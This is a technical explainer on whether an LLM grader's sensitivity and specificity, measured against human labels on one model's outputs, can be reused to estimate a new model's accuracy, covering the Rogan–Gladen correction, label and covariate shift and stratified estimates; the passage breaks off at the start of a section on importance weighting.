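# When a Grader's Validated Error Rates Carry Over to a New AI Model

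## What is reused when a new model is graded with old human labels

Developers measure what an AI model can do by giving it tasks and marking its outputs. A grader is an automated system that does the marking. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes graders written as ordinary code, such as a test suite that runs a program the model has produced, from language models that mark outputs against written criteria. Researchers call a large language model (LLM) used this way an LLM-as-a-judge. Both kinds of grader can mark outputs in bulk for far less than human readers would cost, but both make mistakes. A check for an exact string fails a correct answer that the model phrased in an unexpected way, and a language model can pass an answer that omits something the criteria require.

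To validate a grader, evaluators have people label each output in a sample right or wrong, have the grader mark the same outputs, and count how often the two differ. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a small calibration set has both human labels and grader verdicts, and a much larger set has only verdicts. Human labels cost more than grader verdicts. Anthropic lists human grading as the gold standard for quality, but also as slow, expensive and often dependent on access to experts.

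A grader can mark a new model's outputs immediately, but no human has labelled them yet. The only human labels available are for the previous model's outputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that evaluators collect calibration sets in advance and then leave them fixed while new outputs keep arriving. Fiedler (2026) explains the appeal of reuse in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. If the error rates depend only on the grader and not on the model it marks, additional models need no new human labels. Otherwise, comparing two models requires a separate labelled set for each.

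*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides a real example of the same step. The researchers used a language model to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On the calibration set, the grader recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers applied those rates to 65,704 pairs. The calibration set had no pairs in which both reviewers were human, so applying the rates to those pairs was, in the paper's words, "a plausible but untested assumption".

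Here the grader stays fixed, with the same version and the same prompt. Replacing it is a different problem. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of several language models score the same research proposals, and one of the newer versions gave 93% of them the same score. When a new grader changes the score of unchanged outputs, accuracy figures alone cannot show why, a problem that *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) calls evaluator-replacement ambiguity. As Fiedler points out, evaluators can check a new grader without collecting new labels, by running it on outputs that humans have already labelled. They cannot do the same for a new model, because humans have not yet labelled its outputs.

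### The quantities

Write X for a task together with the model's output, Z for the human label (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and Ẑ for the grader's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail). The true accuracy θ is the share of the model's outputs that humans would label right. The pass rate p is the share that the grader passes. Evaluators want θ and observe p. The following rates connect them:

- Sensitivity, q1 = Pr(Ẑ = 1 | Z = 1), is the share of right outputs that the grader passes.
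- Specificity, q0 = Pr(Ẑ = 0 | Z = 0), is the share of wrong outputs that the grader fails.
- The predictive values are the share of passed outputs that are right, Pr(Z = 1 | Ẑ = 1), and the share of failed outputs that are wrong, Pr(Z = 0 | Ẑ = 0).
- Youden's J = q1 + q0 − 1 puts sensitivity and specificity into one number. It is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one.

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the grader's verdict matches the human label among items with the same human label, while predictive values measure this among items with the same verdict. The two pairs are easy to confuse, and the choice between them matters a good deal.

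Suppose humans have labelled 1,000 outputs of an earlier model whose true accuracy is 0.60, and the grader has sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.80.

| | Humans: right | Humans: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: pass | 540 | 80 | 620 |
| Grader: fail | 60 | 320 | 380 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity and specificity come from the columns. Sensitivity is 540 of 600, or 90%, and specificity is 320 of 400, or 80%, so J is 0.70. The predictive values come from the rows. Of the 620 passed outputs, 540 are right, or 87%. Of the 380 failed outputs, 320 are wrong, or 84%.

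All of these rates are defined by treating the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that human labellers agree or that some protocol settles their disagreements. When people disagree about what counts as a right answer, sensitivity and specificity measure the grader against one side's view.

### The pass-rate identity

An output can earn a pass in two ways. It can be right and correctly passed, which happens to a share θ·q1 of all outputs. Or it can be wrong and slip through, which happens to a share (1 − θ)(1 − q0). Nothing else produces a pass, so

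p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0).

For the predecessor this gives 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62, the 620 passes in the table.

Collecting the terms in θ rewrites the identity as p = (1 − q0) + J·θ. For a grader with constant error rates, this is a straight line with slope J and intercept 1 − q0, the pass rate of a model that gets everything wrong. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gap between two models' pass rates is therefore J times the true gap. If J is 0.70, a true improvement of 20 percentage points raises the pass rate by 14 points.

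The line also shows when the raw pass rate is too high or too low. It equals the true accuracy only where wrongly passed outputs balance wrongly failed ones, and Lee and colleagues put that point at θ = (1 − q0)/(2 − q0 − q1). Here it is 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67. The pass rate overstates accuracy below that point and understates it above. A predecessor at 0.60 therefore looks slightly better than it is, and a much better successor could look worse than it is under the same grader with the same error rates.

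The identity holds for every model and every grader, but only when q1 and q0 are the values for that model's outputs. For the successor, evaluators observe p but don't know θ, q1 or q0. Old labels can help only if evaluators assume a link between these unknowns and something measured on the predecessor.

### Why "agreement with humans" does not carry over

The figure that evaluators most often give for a grader is simpler than any of these: the share of outputs on which it and the humans give the same mark. Papers call it accuracy, agreement or exact match. In the notation above it is

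agreement = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)·q0,

an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how often the model happens to be right. For the predecessor it is 0.86. The same grader with the same error rates would score 0.82 on a model that is right 20% of the time, and about 0.90 on one that is right 95% of the time.

Overall agreement changes more with the share of people who have the condition when sensitivity and specificity are further apart. In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives the example of a medical test used on 220 people. The test is correct for 44 of the 51 people with the condition and 168 of the 169 without it, or 96% overall. With the same error rates, it would be correct for only 89% of a population in which 80% had the condition. The FDA also discourages test makers from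 reporting agreement alone because it can hide a seriously low sensitivity or specificity.

Plain accuracy can even rank two graders in the wrong order. Collot and colleagues compare two graders that look for safety violations in a labelled set where 8.3% of the outputs are violations. The first catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless outputs, while the second catches 57% and clears 92%. The second has the higher plain accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, because most of the set is harmless. The first has the higher Youden's J (the sum of the two rates minus one), 0.61 to 0.49, and would also have the higher plain accuracy if half the outputs were violations.

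Cohen's kappa, a common alternative, corrects the observed agreement a for the agreement c that two raters would reach by chance: κ = (a − c)/(1 − c). It carries over to a new model no better than raw agreement does. For the grader in the example, kappa is 0.71 on the predecessor and would be 0.39 on a model that is right 95% of the time, even though raw agreement would rise. The literature has many such gaps between raw agreement and kappa. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, and attributes the difference to one rating category that dominated the data. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language-model graders and found that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired answers with human preferences, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Part of that gap probably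 arises because their agreement figure leaves out the comparisons that humans called ties. Chance agreement would have to be 71% to explain the whole gap.

Statistics computed without human labels are a worse guide to a grader's accuracy. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had a language model mark short answers against ten-point checklists and computed a standard coefficient of internal consistency. The coefficient was 0.5223 for the grader's verdicts, 4.72% of which were wrong, and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. In simulation, changing only the set of answers moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 at the same error rate. The two rates that Zhu recommends reporting gave a useful description of the grader. It accepted 10.4% of the checklist points that were absent from the answers and rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

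Sensitivity is calculated only from right outputs and specificity only from wrong ones, so a change in the proportion of right to wrong outputs does not by itself alter either. Both can still change for other reasons. For example, if wrong outputs become harder to recognise as wrong, specificity falls whatever the proportion. The FDA warns that two studies of one medical test can arrive at different values for both rates if they enrol different kinds of people.

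### One pass rate, four readings

Suppose the evaluators run the unchanged grader on the successor's outputs and find a pass rate of 0.76, against 0.62 for the predecessor. They want to estimate the successor's true accuracy, but they have only the old table of 1,000 labelled outputs and no new labels.

| Reading | Calculation | Estimate of θ | What has to be equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 0.76 | 0.76 | The successor's pass rate and its true accuracy |
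| Same average error | 0.76 − (0.62 − 0.60) | 0.74 | The gap between pass rate and accuracy, for both models |
| Same predictive values | 0.76 × 0.87 + 0.24 × 0.16 | 0.70 | The share of right outputs among passes, and among fails, for both models |
| Same sensitivity and specificity | (0.76 − 0.20)/0.70 | 0.80 | q1 and q0, for both models |

The equalities are based on a table by Lee and colleagues that lists five estimators of true accuracy and the assumption behind each. The estimate from the calibration set alone is not included here. It does not use the new model's outputs and repeats the old model's 0.60, so it is correct only if the two models are equally accurate.

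The raw reading does not use the old labels. It is accurate only if the grader's two kinds of mistake cancel out on the new model, and they did not quite cancel out on the old one.

The second reading subtracts the two points by which the grader overstated the predecessor's result. This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that combines many grader verdicts with a few human labels to correct the verdicts' average error. Lee and colleagues state that the method assumes the error Z − Ẑ has the same distribution under both models, but the estimate is right on average as long as the mean error is the same.

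The third reading applies the rates found among the old outputs to the successor's passes and fails separately, counting 87% of the passes and 16% of the fails as right. In effect, this reweights the old labelled outputs until 76% of them are passes, a very simple case of importance weighting (counting old outputs more or less heavily so that their mix matches the new model's).

The fourth reading solves the pass-rate identity for θ, using the old values of q1 and q0. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening.

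On the predecessor itself, the last three methods all return 0.60. Chen and colleagues analyse this setting, where the labelled and unlabelled outputs are random draws from one pool, so the choice between methods is a matter of statistical precision. With a new model, the choice depends on which assumption one accepts. The estimates range from 0.70 to 0.80, an improvement of 10 to 20 points over the predecessor depending on the method. More labels on the predecessor's outputs would not narrow that range, because the methods would still disagree even if the old rates were known exactly.

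The two readings also cannot both be true. If q1 and q0 have carried over and the successor's accuracy is 0.80, then 95% of its passed outputs and 33% of its failed outputs are right, compared with 87% and 16% for the old model. The grader's average error has also changed from two points too generous to four points too harsh. If instead the predictive values have carried over and the accuracy is 0.70, the grader's sensitivity must have risen to about 0.95 and its specificity must have dropped to about 0.67. Both readings give a pass rate of exactly 0.76, so the verdicts alone are not enough to tell which is correct.

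Lee and colleagues go further and describe the calibration-only, average-error and predictive-value estimators as valid only when true accuracy has not changed. This is correct for the last two if, as they assume, the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Without that assumption, the claim does not hold. In the account with an accuracy of 0.70, accuracy rises by ten points and the old predictive values still give the right answer. Whether the assumption is sound for a given grader and pair of models depends on the outputs and cannot be settled by algebra.

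The literature offers three conditions that would justify carrying something over:

- Under label shift, the share of right outputs changes, but right outputs as a group, and wrong outputs as a group, look the same as before, so an unchanged grader keeps its error rates and the answer is 0.80.
- Conditional-error invariance asks for less and also gives 0.80: the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models, whatever else about the outputs changes.
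- Under covariate shift, the mix of outputs changes but the chance that a human calls a given kind of output right does not, which gives 0.70 if the only "kinds" that evaluators distinguish are passed and failed.

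## The view that the grader's error rates carry over and only the share of right answers changes

Lee and colleagues argue for reusing old error rates by splitting an evaluation into two parts. The first is the share of right outputs, Pr(Z), which depends on the model and the tasks, and which they allow to change by any amount. The second is the grader's behaviour, Pr(Ẑ | Z), which is how often it passes right outputs and how often it passes wrong ones. They assume this behaviour stays the same because evaluators run the same grader with the same prompt on old and new outputs.

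If this view is right, evaluating each later model takes only one run of the grader and one line of arithmetic, and nobody has to guess beforehand whether the model is better or worse than the last one. Epidemiologists already work this way. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues estimate how many pregnant women in an East African survey had HIV by applying the rapid test's sensitivity and specificity from a separate validation study to the survey results.

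### Label shift

The best-known reason to expect constant error rates is label shift, also known as prior probability shift. It requires that

Pr_new(X = x | Z = z) = Pr_old(X = x | Z = z) for every output x and both labels z.

In *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, Tasche (2023) traces research on this condition back to at least 1966. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) describes a typical case, in which medical researchers train a classifier on equal numbers of people with and without a disease. Doctors then use it on the public, where the disease has a different frequency. The paper's correction for this difference assumes that sick people in the study resemble sick people elsewhere, and that the same is true of healthy people. Saerens and colleagues call this "a natural requirement", because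 it amounts to choosing the study's participants only by whether they have the disease.

A causal argument also supports this view. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a program that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. For months it flags about 0.1% of patients, but in January it flags 5%. An outbreak changes how many people have pneumonia but not what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the general rule that assuming label shift is reasonable when the label causes the features, as diseases cause symptoms.

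Grading does not fit this rule well. A human reads the output and then decides on the label, and Lee and colleagues define the label as a function of the task and the output. Two models that both fail a task may fail in different ways, which weakens the defence that a model's ability to solve the task determines its output as a disease determines symptoms. Because the label depends on the output, the main reason for expecting label shift is gone, but label shift is still possible. *Dive into Deep Learning* points out that label shift and covariate shift can both hold when the features fully determine the label.

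Label shift can be impossible when both models answer the same fixed set of tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the predecessor answers 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones correctly. Its accuracy is 0.60, and three-quarters of its right outputs are answers to easy tasks. Now suppose the successor's accuracy is 0.80. Under label shift, three-quarters of its right outputs must also be answers to easy tasks. Right answers to easy tasks would then make up 60% of all its outputs, which is impossible because only 50% of the tasks are easy.

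Let a be the predecessor's success rate on some task and b the successor's, and let θ_old and θ_new be their overall accuracies. Label shift requires b/a = θ_new/θ_old and (1 − b)/(1 − a) = (1 − θ_new)/(1 − θ_old) on every task. If accuracy has changed, the only solution is a = θ_old and b = θ_new, so each model must have the same success rate on every task. Hardly any real benchmark meets this condition. Label shift does hold when evaluators take one model's outputs and change the proportions of right and wrong ones, for instance to include more errors in a calibration set. For two different models on the same benchmark, evaluators need a weaker condition to justify reusing the grader's error rates.

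### From label shift to constant error rates

The weaker condition is conditional-error invariance: sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models. It follows from label shift. Let g(x) be the probability that the grader passes output x. Then

Pr_new(Ẑ = 1 | Z = z) = Σ g(x) · Pr_new(X = x | Z = z)
= Σ g(x) · Pr_old(X = x | Z = z)
= Pr_old(Ẑ = 1 | Z = z),

where the sums run over all outputs x. The first line holds because the verdict depends only on the output, and the second is label shift. Setting z = 1 gives equal sensitivities and z = 0 gives equal specificities. Lipton and colleagues prove the same result for any fixed predictor, however inaccurate.

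The proof assumes that the grader's verdict depends only on X. The proof fails if the grader has information about which model wrote the output, or if the supplier changes the grader's underlying language model between the two evaluations. It also fails if evaluators put several models' outputs in one prompt, because the verdict on one output may then depend on the others.

Error rates can carry over even when label shift fails. Suppose a model's wrong answers are either arithmetic slips or misread questions, and the grader catches 80% of each. Misread questions make up half of the predecessor's errors and nine in ten of the successor's. The mix of wrong outputs differs, so label shift fails, but specificity is 0.80 for both models. In a more practical example, the successor can write longer explanations in a different style without changing the verdicts of a check that reads only the final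 number in an answer.

Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, call the weaker condition "weak prior shift" and prove that it is enough for the correction below to converge on the true share. Unlike label shift, this condition depends on the grader, so it can hold between two models when a test suite marks their outputs but fail when a language model marks the same outputs.

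Psychometricians use the term "measurement invariance" for the corresponding property of a test. A school test has it if pupils of equal ability have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to. Here the groups are the models, the human label takes the place of ability, and the score is the grader's verdict. Biologists face the same requirement when they use a classifier to label events in microscope videos. In *Inference with generalizable classifier predictions*, Evans, Weinberg and colleagues (2021) state that the classifier must perform equally well in every experimental condition that researchers compare. They add that classifiers often fail to do this unless researchers design for it, because the purpose of an experiment is often to show that the conditions differ. Developers likewise build a new model to be different from the old one.

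### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Under conditional-error invariance, evaluators know everything in the pass-rate identity p = (1 − q0) + J·θ except θ. They subtract 1 − q0 and divide by J:

θ̂ = (p + q0 − 1) / J.

Rogan and Gladen (1978) introduced this adjustment in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* because the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease. For the successor with a pass rate of 0.76, the adjustment gives the 0.80 shown in the table of four readings.

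The formula fails when J is 0, because the pass rate is then the same at every true accuracy. It can also give accuracy estimates below 0 or above 1. If sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.80, the pass rate must lie between 0.20 and 0.90, and a pass rate of 0.93 would give an accuracy of 1.04. Edwards and colleagues explain that such an estimate means the observed pass rate is incompatible with the error rates, possibly because the validation data do not carry over. Sampling error can also produce such an estimate when the true accuracy is close to 0 or 1. The code that Lee and colleagues supply replaces these estimates with 0 or 1, so evaluators who use it should also look at the original estimate.

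As long as J is positive, correcting several models' scores with the same pair of error rates widens the gaps between them but never changes their order. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots using human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. With Gemini-3-Flash as the grader, the raw scores never matched the human ranking in 100 random splits of the data, while the corrected scores matched it in 37. The researchers estimated error rates separately for each chatbot. Shared rates could not have produced that improvement, which suggests that the grader's rates were not the same for all six.

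Evaluators should also measure the grader's error rates on outputs that were not used to build or tune it. Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on equal numbers from two classes and applied it to test sets with other proportions. When the true share of one class was 10%, the corrected estimate averaged 18.1%, even though they had built the test sets so that label shift held. They had counted the network's errors on its own training data, and the estimate was probably off because the network made fewer mistakes there than on new cases. The same problem arises when evaluators adjust a grader's prompt until it agrees with the calibration labels.

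### Why a weak grader makes the estimate imprecise

Let n be the number of successor outputs that the grader has marked, and let m1 and m0 be the numbers of right and wrong outputs in the calibration set. If the two samples are independent, the variance of the estimate is approximately

Var(θ̂) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / J².

The terms in the bracket are the sampling errors of the pass rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. As the share of wrong outputs rises, errors in specificity matter more and errors in sensitivity matter less.

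The variance is divided by J² because the line has slope J. An error of one point in the pass rate therefore becomes an error of 1/J points in the estimated accuracy, and variance scales with the square of the error.

In the running example, the calibration set has 600 right and 400 wrong outputs. If the grader marks 10,000 of the successor's outputs, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.77 to 0.83. Evaluators would need human labels on about 600 of the successor's own outputs to match the precision they get from the 1,000 old labels. With a weaker grader, whose sensitivity is 0.70 and specificity 0.65, J falls to 0.35 and the standard error rises to 4.7 points. About 70 new labels would then give the same precision as the 1,000 old ones. These figures cover only sampling error and assume that the error rates have carried over.

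A corrected estimate can be very uncertain when one of the error rates was measured on few cases, as in the HIV survey. Of 225 women tested, 12 (5.3%) were positive. The validation study estimated sensitivity at 0.941 from 221 people with HIV, and specificity at 0.969 from only 32 people without it. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. By the formula above, about four-fifths of the variance in the corrected prevalence comes from uncertainty about specificity. Evaluators have a similar problem when the previous model was very accurate, because it produced few wrong outputs on which to measure the grader's specificity.

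The Rogan–Gladen correction protects against a change in accuracy, but it gives a less precise estimate than prediction-powered inference when accuracy has not changed. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference, which corrects only the average error, has a strictly smaller asymptotic variance if the calibration set and the new outputs come from the same distribution. If the successor in the example were exactly like its predecessor, the standard error would be 1.3 points for prediction-powered inference and 1.7 points for the Rogan–Gladen correction. Using only the share of right outputs among the old human labels, without a grader, would give a standard error of 1.5 points.

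### What happens when only accuracy changes

Lee and colleagues simulated the situation in which the correction should do best. They gave the grader a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, fixed the accuracy of the new outputs at 0.5, and varied the accuracy of the calibration set from 0.25 to 0.75. They averaged over 10,000 runs, each with 1,000 new outputs and 200 calibration items. Only the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed unbiased throughout. The settings imply the following estimates in large samples, where the true accuracy is always 0.50.

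| Method | Calibration accuracy 0.25 | Calibration accuracy 0.50 | Calibration accuracy 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Old human labels alone | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Same average error | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Same predictive values | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The methods that reuse an average error or predictive values bias the estimate towards the old model's accuracy. An evaluator who used them on a much better successor would understate the improvement.

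The simulation strongly supports the correction if conditional-error invariance holds, but it can't show that invariance holds, because it assumes it by generating all verdicts from the same two error rates. The test on Chatbot Arena data doesn't show it either. For each chatbot, the researchers put a random 10% of its comparisons in the calibration set and evaluated on the other 90%, so they never applied one chatbot's error rates to another.

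### More than two grades

Many graders give marks on a scale. With k grades, a table of k rows and k columns, the confusion matrix, replaces sensitivity and specificity. Its entry in row a and column b is the probability that the grader gives grade a to an output that humans would give grade b. If M is this matrix, the pass-rate identity becomes

(shares of each grade given by the grader) = M × (shares of each grade given by humans),

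and evaluators multiply both sides by the inverse of M. The assumption is now that the whole matrix is the same for both models.

Lee and colleagues tried this on 1,000 simulated papers with six grades from "strong reject" to "strong accept", using a simulated grader that favoured the middle of the scale. Humans would have given 250 papers a "weak accept". The grader gave that mark to 312 on average. The correction brought the figure down to 265, but raised the standard error over ten repetitions from 2.4 to 11.8 papers. Six grades require 30 error rates instead of two, and the simulation had 200 calibration items for estimating them all. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare grades, or restricting the matrix to allow confusion only between neighbouring grades.

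A matrix that is hard to invert causes the same kind of problem as a small J. Lipton and colleagues show that their bound on the squared error grows as one over the square of the matrix's smallest eigenvalue. If the grader cannot tell two grades apart, that eigenvalue is 0 and the method fails. The calibration set must also include examples of every grade that the successor's outputs deserve.

When humans mark outputs only as right or wrong but the grader gives a numerical score, evaluators can keep the score instead of turning it into a pass or a fail. Vaz and colleagues use

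θ̂ = (mean score of new outputs − mean score of old wrong outputs) / (mean score of old right outputs − mean score of old wrong outputs).

This method is the Rogan–Gladen correction when the scores are 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. On five data sets, using scores gave a smaller error than using yes/no verdicts in essentially every setting. Scores also allow a partial check of the assumption. If it holds, the new scores must be a mixture of the old scores for right outputs and the old scores for wrong ones. Vaz and colleagues test this statistically, but a successor can pass the test even when the assumption is false.

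### Specificity is an average over kinds of wrong answer

The main objection to this view is that the same grader with the same prompt can have different error rates on different models. Keeping the grader fixed ensures that it treats a given output the same way whichever model wrote it, so Pr(Ẑ | X) is constant. But specificity is an average of the grader's behaviour over all the wrong outputs a model produces, and another model can produce different ones.

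Suppose half of the predecessor's errors are obvious and half are subtle, and the grader catches 95% of the obvious ones and 65% of the subtle ones. Its specificity is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.80. If 80% of the successor's errors are subtle, specificity falls to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.71, even though the grader catches each kind of error at the same rate as before.

Sensitivity is also an average over different kinds of right answers. Suppose the grader passes 98% of right answers in a familiar form and 82% of those in an unfamiliar form. With equal numbers of each, sensitivity is 0.90. If three-quarters of the successor's right answers take an unfamiliar form, sensitivity falls to 0.86.

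In general, if w_k is the share of a model's errors that are of kind k and c_k is the share of that kind that the grader catches, then

q0 = Σ w_k·c_k.

Reusing the error rates is safe if the shares w_k stay the same or if the grader catches every kind of wrong answer equally often. Otherwise, it is safe only if the changes in the mix cancel out. Label shift would make reuse safe because it rules out any change in the shares. Few evaluators can claim that their grader catches every kind equally often.

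Machine-learning researchers have met this problem elsewhere. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* warns that methods that correct only for class proportions may fail when the contents of the classes also change. The paper's solution divides each class into unknown subclasses, assumes that only their proportions change, and estimates the new proportions from unlabelled data. Evaluators cannot do the same with a single yes/no verdict per output, because they cannot estimate both the share of right outputs and the mix of errors among the wrong ones from the pass rate alone.

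A change in specificity has a limited effect on the estimate when few outputs are wrong, which is a fair point in favor of reuse. In the example, the drop from 0.80 to 0.71 would put the successor's accuracy at 0.77 instead of 0.80. Sensitivity matters more for an accurate model, and the smaller drop from 0.90 to 0.86 would raise the estimate from 0.80 to about 0.85. Whether such differences occur in practice has to be measured, because keeping the grader and prompt fixed does not rule them out. Lee and colleagues list response length, style and prompt type as factors that could break their assumption.

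### Separate error rates for each kind of output

Their reply is to estimate separate error rates for different kinds of output. Evaluators divide the calibration set into groups, or strata, by some feature that affects the grader, such as the length of the answer. They measure sensitivity and specificity in each stratum, sort the successor's outputs in the same way, correct each stratum's pass rate, and average the results. If v_s is the share of the successor's outputs in stratum s, then

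θ̂ = Σ v_s · (p_s + q0_s − 1) / J_s.

Suppose the grader's sensitivity is 0.90 at any length, but it catches 90% of wrong short answers and only 60% of wrong long ones. Two-thirds of the predecessor's wrong answers were short, so the grader's overall specificity on that model was 0.80. Half of the successor's answers are short.

| Successor's outputs | Pass rate | Specificity | J | Corrected accuracy |
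|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Long | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| All, corrected by stratum | 0.76 | – | – | 0.75 |
| All, with the old overall rates | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The overall pass rate is still 0.76, but the estimated share of right answers falls from 0.80 to 0.75 because the grader was passing many long wrong answers and most of the successor's errors are long.

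Within each stratum, the correction still assumes that the grader's error rates carry over. The successor can write more long answers and can be right more or less often at each length, but the grader must catch the same share of its wrong long answers as it did of the predecessor's. Grouping answers by length will not show whether those errors have become subtler. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) calls a stricter version of this assumption sparse joint shift. Under sparse joint shift, the labels and a few features may change together, but the distribution of everything else about the items, given those labels and features, stays the same. Label shift is the special case with no such features. Tasche uses the same condition to justify a "conditional confusion matrix approach", which corrects stratum by stratum.

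More strata make the assumption easier to believe but the estimate less precise. Each stratum needs enough right and wrong outputs in the calibration set, and J is small in any stratum where the grader is weak. In the example, if the predecessor's 600 right outputs were split evenly between short and long, the standard error would rise from about 1.6 points to 2.3. Dividing the outputs further by subject and format would soon leave strata with only a few labelled errors.

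The choice of strata is also limited because evaluators must be able to sort the successor's outputs without reading them. They can sort by length, file format or programming language. They can also sort by type of task, which is known before the model writes anything and is the same for both models. The most useful division in the earlier example, between obvious and subtle errors, would require a person to look at the outputs.

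## The view that human verdicts on the same kind of output stay the same

The Rogan–Gladen correction groups outputs by their human label and assumes that the grader treats each group the same way when the model changes. Evaluators can instead group outputs by content and assume that humans judge each group as they did before. If people would give an answer the same verdict whichever model wrote it, the old labels show which kinds of answer tend to be right. Evaluators then only need to find out how many answers of each kind the successor produces, which requires no new labels.

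The condition behind this approach is covariate shift:

Pr_new(Z = 1 | X = x) = Pr_old(Z = 1 | X = x) for every output x.

This view assumes that the mix of outputs (the covariates) can change in any way while the chance that a human calls a given output right stays the same. Tasche describes this as possibly the most popular assumption of its type. It also fits grading better than label shift does, because the output comes before the human verdict.

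Evaluators can't confirm from their data that human verdicts on the same kind of output stay the same, because they have the successor's outputs but no human verdicts on them to compare with the old ones. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, list this assumption, called covariate shift, among those that observable data cannot directly test. Tasche points out that such data also can't distinguish covariate shift from label shift. Any argument for covariate shift has to come from knowledge of the raters and the outputs.

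### Three levels of detail

How plausible the condition is depends on what evaluators count as the same kind of output. They can match outputs on the full text, on a few measured features, or only on the grader's verdict.

If outputs count as the same kind only when their full text is identical, the condition is true almost by definition. Raters whose standards have not changed, and who don't know which model wrote an answer, have no reason to judge two identical answers differently. But two models almost never write the same long answer, so the old labels do not apply directly to the new outputs. Exact matches are common only for very short answers, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test.

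At the next level, evaluators replace the text with a few features T(X), such as its length and the grader's score, and assume that

Pr_new(Z = 1 | T = t) = Pr_old(Z = 1 | T = t).

For example, long answers that score 8 out of 10 must be right equally often for both models. Matches are now easy to find, but the assumption is much stronger. It implies that the successor is no better than its predecessor within any group, so all of its improvement must come from answers moving between groups, such as from low scores to high ones.

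The coarsest version uses the grader's verdict as the only feature, so it assumes that the predictive values are constant. This assumption gave the estimate of 0.70 in the third reading of the pass rate. It is simple to use because evaluators need only the old table and the new pass rate. But it can easily be false, because if the grader's error rates stay the same, the predictive values change with the model's accuracy.

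Covariate shift can hold for the full text but fail for the verdict. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, gives an example with one measurement and two classes. In the old population, 30% of cases are positive, and the measurement averages 1.5 for positives and 0 for negatives, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. In the new population, the measurement averages 2.5, but the chance that a case is positive at any given value is the same, so covariate shift holds. About 76% of the new cases are positive. Suppose researchers record only whether the measurement is above 0.75, halfway between the two old averages. Applying the old predictive values to the new cases gives an estimate of 56% positive, and no other cut-off gives the right answer. The estimate is too low because most new cases lie far above the cut-off, where nearly all cases are positive, while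 many of the old cases were borderline.

Label shift does not have this weakness, because it still holds for any summary of the outputs. The Rogan–Gladen correction can therefore work with verdicts alone.

A few features can still be enough for a particular pair of models. Tasche shows that this is true exactly when, within each group of outputs that share those features, how much more often the successor writes an output than the old model did is unrelated to whether humans would call it right. For example, the long answers that the grader passes may include some with invented references. If the successor differs mainly by inventing fewer references, it writes fewer of the wrong answers in this group, so the old model's share of right answers is too low for the successor. That share can instead be too high if developers chose the successor for its high grades. For the verdicts to carry over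 to every possible successor, the features would have to capture everything in the text that affects the human verdict, which a few numbers rarely do.

Describing outputs by more features makes the assumption more plausible but makes matching outputs harder to find. Statisticians face the same trade-off when they compare people who received a treatment with people who did not. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that researchers often justify such comparisons by including more covariates, which makes overlap between the two groups harder to achieve. They prove that strict overlap limits how far the groups' average covariates can differ, and that the limit tightens as the number of covariates grows. So the more features evaluators use to describe two models' outputs, the more alike those outputs would have to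 be, on average, for strict overlap to hold.

### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, evaluators can estimate the successor's accuracy by reweighting the old labels. Let w(x) = Pr_new(X = x) / Pr_old(X = x), which is how many times more often the successor produces output x than the labelled set contains it. Then

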